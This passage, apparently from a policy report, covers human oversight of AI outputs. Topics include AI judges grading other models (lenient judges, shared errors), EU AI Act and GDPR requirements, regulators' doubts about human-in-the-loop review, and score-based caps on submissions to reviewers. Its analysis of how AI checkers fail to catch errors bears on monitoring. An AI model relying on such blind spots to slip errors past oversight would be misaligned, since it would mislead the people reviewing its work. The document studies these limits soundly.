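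Many judges accepted answers too readily. If a model is right 80% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time but catches no errors. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5, yet using it would have required about four times as much human checking as a simple random sample. The best result came from using GPT-5.5 to judge the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced human checking by about 31%. Deployers usually want to check their strongest model, for which a clearly stronger judge may not exist.

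These results concern estimates of average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which is a different task from catching individual errors. Anthropic's classifier was far better than people at catching dangerous commands, but it only had to recognise harmful actions, not decide whether the agent's work was correct.

People can look for shared errors by checking a random sample of the answers that both systems accept. In the example above, a sample of 300 would contain one or two errors if the systems' mistakes were independent and about eight if half of them were shared. At two minutes per answer, checking the sample costs €400. An AI checker can therefore greatly reduce human review, as long as people keep testing how the two systems perform together.

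### What the law still requires of a person

Article 14 of the AI Act assigns oversight to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. Because the article rarely requires them to read each output, a deployer could use an AI checker to select which outputs they see. But an AI checker cannot replace either of the two people who must confirm a biometric match.

An AI checker also doesn't help a company stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because a decision that two machines make together is still solely automated. The lender described earlier, with 100,000 applications a year, would still need a person to consider each one. AI could gather the payslips and point out inconsistencies, which might cut a genuine review from 12 minutes to eight and the yearly cost from €800,000 to €533,000. But if the officer then read only the AI's summary, a court might doubt that the officer's involvement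 was meaningful.

O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal to delay laws until AI can handle compliance would not suit a human oversight requirement. The paperwork may become nearly free, but a law delayed until AI could also do the human's part would never take effect. Naito makes the related point that if a person who is responsible for an output approves it because an untested AI checker accepted it, they are in effect certifying something nobody has reviewed.

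Some financial regulators doubt that a human in the loop is the right control. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that it matters more for a firm to retain overall accountability. Their comments do not change the law, so a European bank that uses AI for credit scoring will still have to comply with Article 14.

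The evidence on approval fatigue supports their doubts, and their approach could be much cheaper. Suppose a bank's agents produce a million outputs a year. Having someone read each one for two minutes would cost €1.33 million. If a senior manager were accountable instead, the bank might spend about €6,700 a year checking a random sample of 5,000 outputs and €20,000 a year running a 750-case test every quarter. Even with a four-person team to investigate problems, which would cost another €256,000 a year, the total would be less than a quarter of the cost of reading every output.

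But like the random sampling described earlier, this does little to protect individual customers. If 1% of the million outputs are wrong, the sample will contain about 50 of the 10,000 errors. Missing the rest may be acceptable for internal summaries or small refunds that the bank can easily correct. For a refused mortgage or a frozen account, the bank has good reason to pay for individual review as well. The manager also needs the power to stop the agents.

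### Limiting what enters review

An organisation can also protect its reviewers by limiting how much work reaches them. Naito proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit documents and AI has made them easy to write. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI. In 2026 arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, limited each person to two submissions a month.

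A patent application with 50 claims and 120 pages takes far longer to examine than one with three claims and ten pages, so Naito would limit submissions by score rather than by number. Each submission's score would be based on features that a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references. The office would accept work up to a fixed total score, and anyone who wanted to submit more would have to wait. Applying the limit would take none of the reviewers' time, because nobody has to judge the content.

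In Naito's simulations, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The growth rates were assumed, and in most of the simulations the advantage disappeared if the effect on submissions wore off within about six years. Waiting also harms people with urgent cases. A large company can get around a per-person limit by submitting through more people.

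A deployer that runs its own agents can set a limit more easily, since it controls how much they produce. Suppose a benefits office has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on ten-minute reviews, so they can handle 360 cases a day. If agents prepare 450, the office can cut each review to eight minutes, which nobody outside will notice, or let 90 cases a day wait. If the agents must stop at 360 cases a day, 1,800 claimants are waiting after 20 working days, and the manager has to explain why. Clearing the extra 90 cases would take 15 hours of review and cost €600 each day, so the office would need about three more reviewers.
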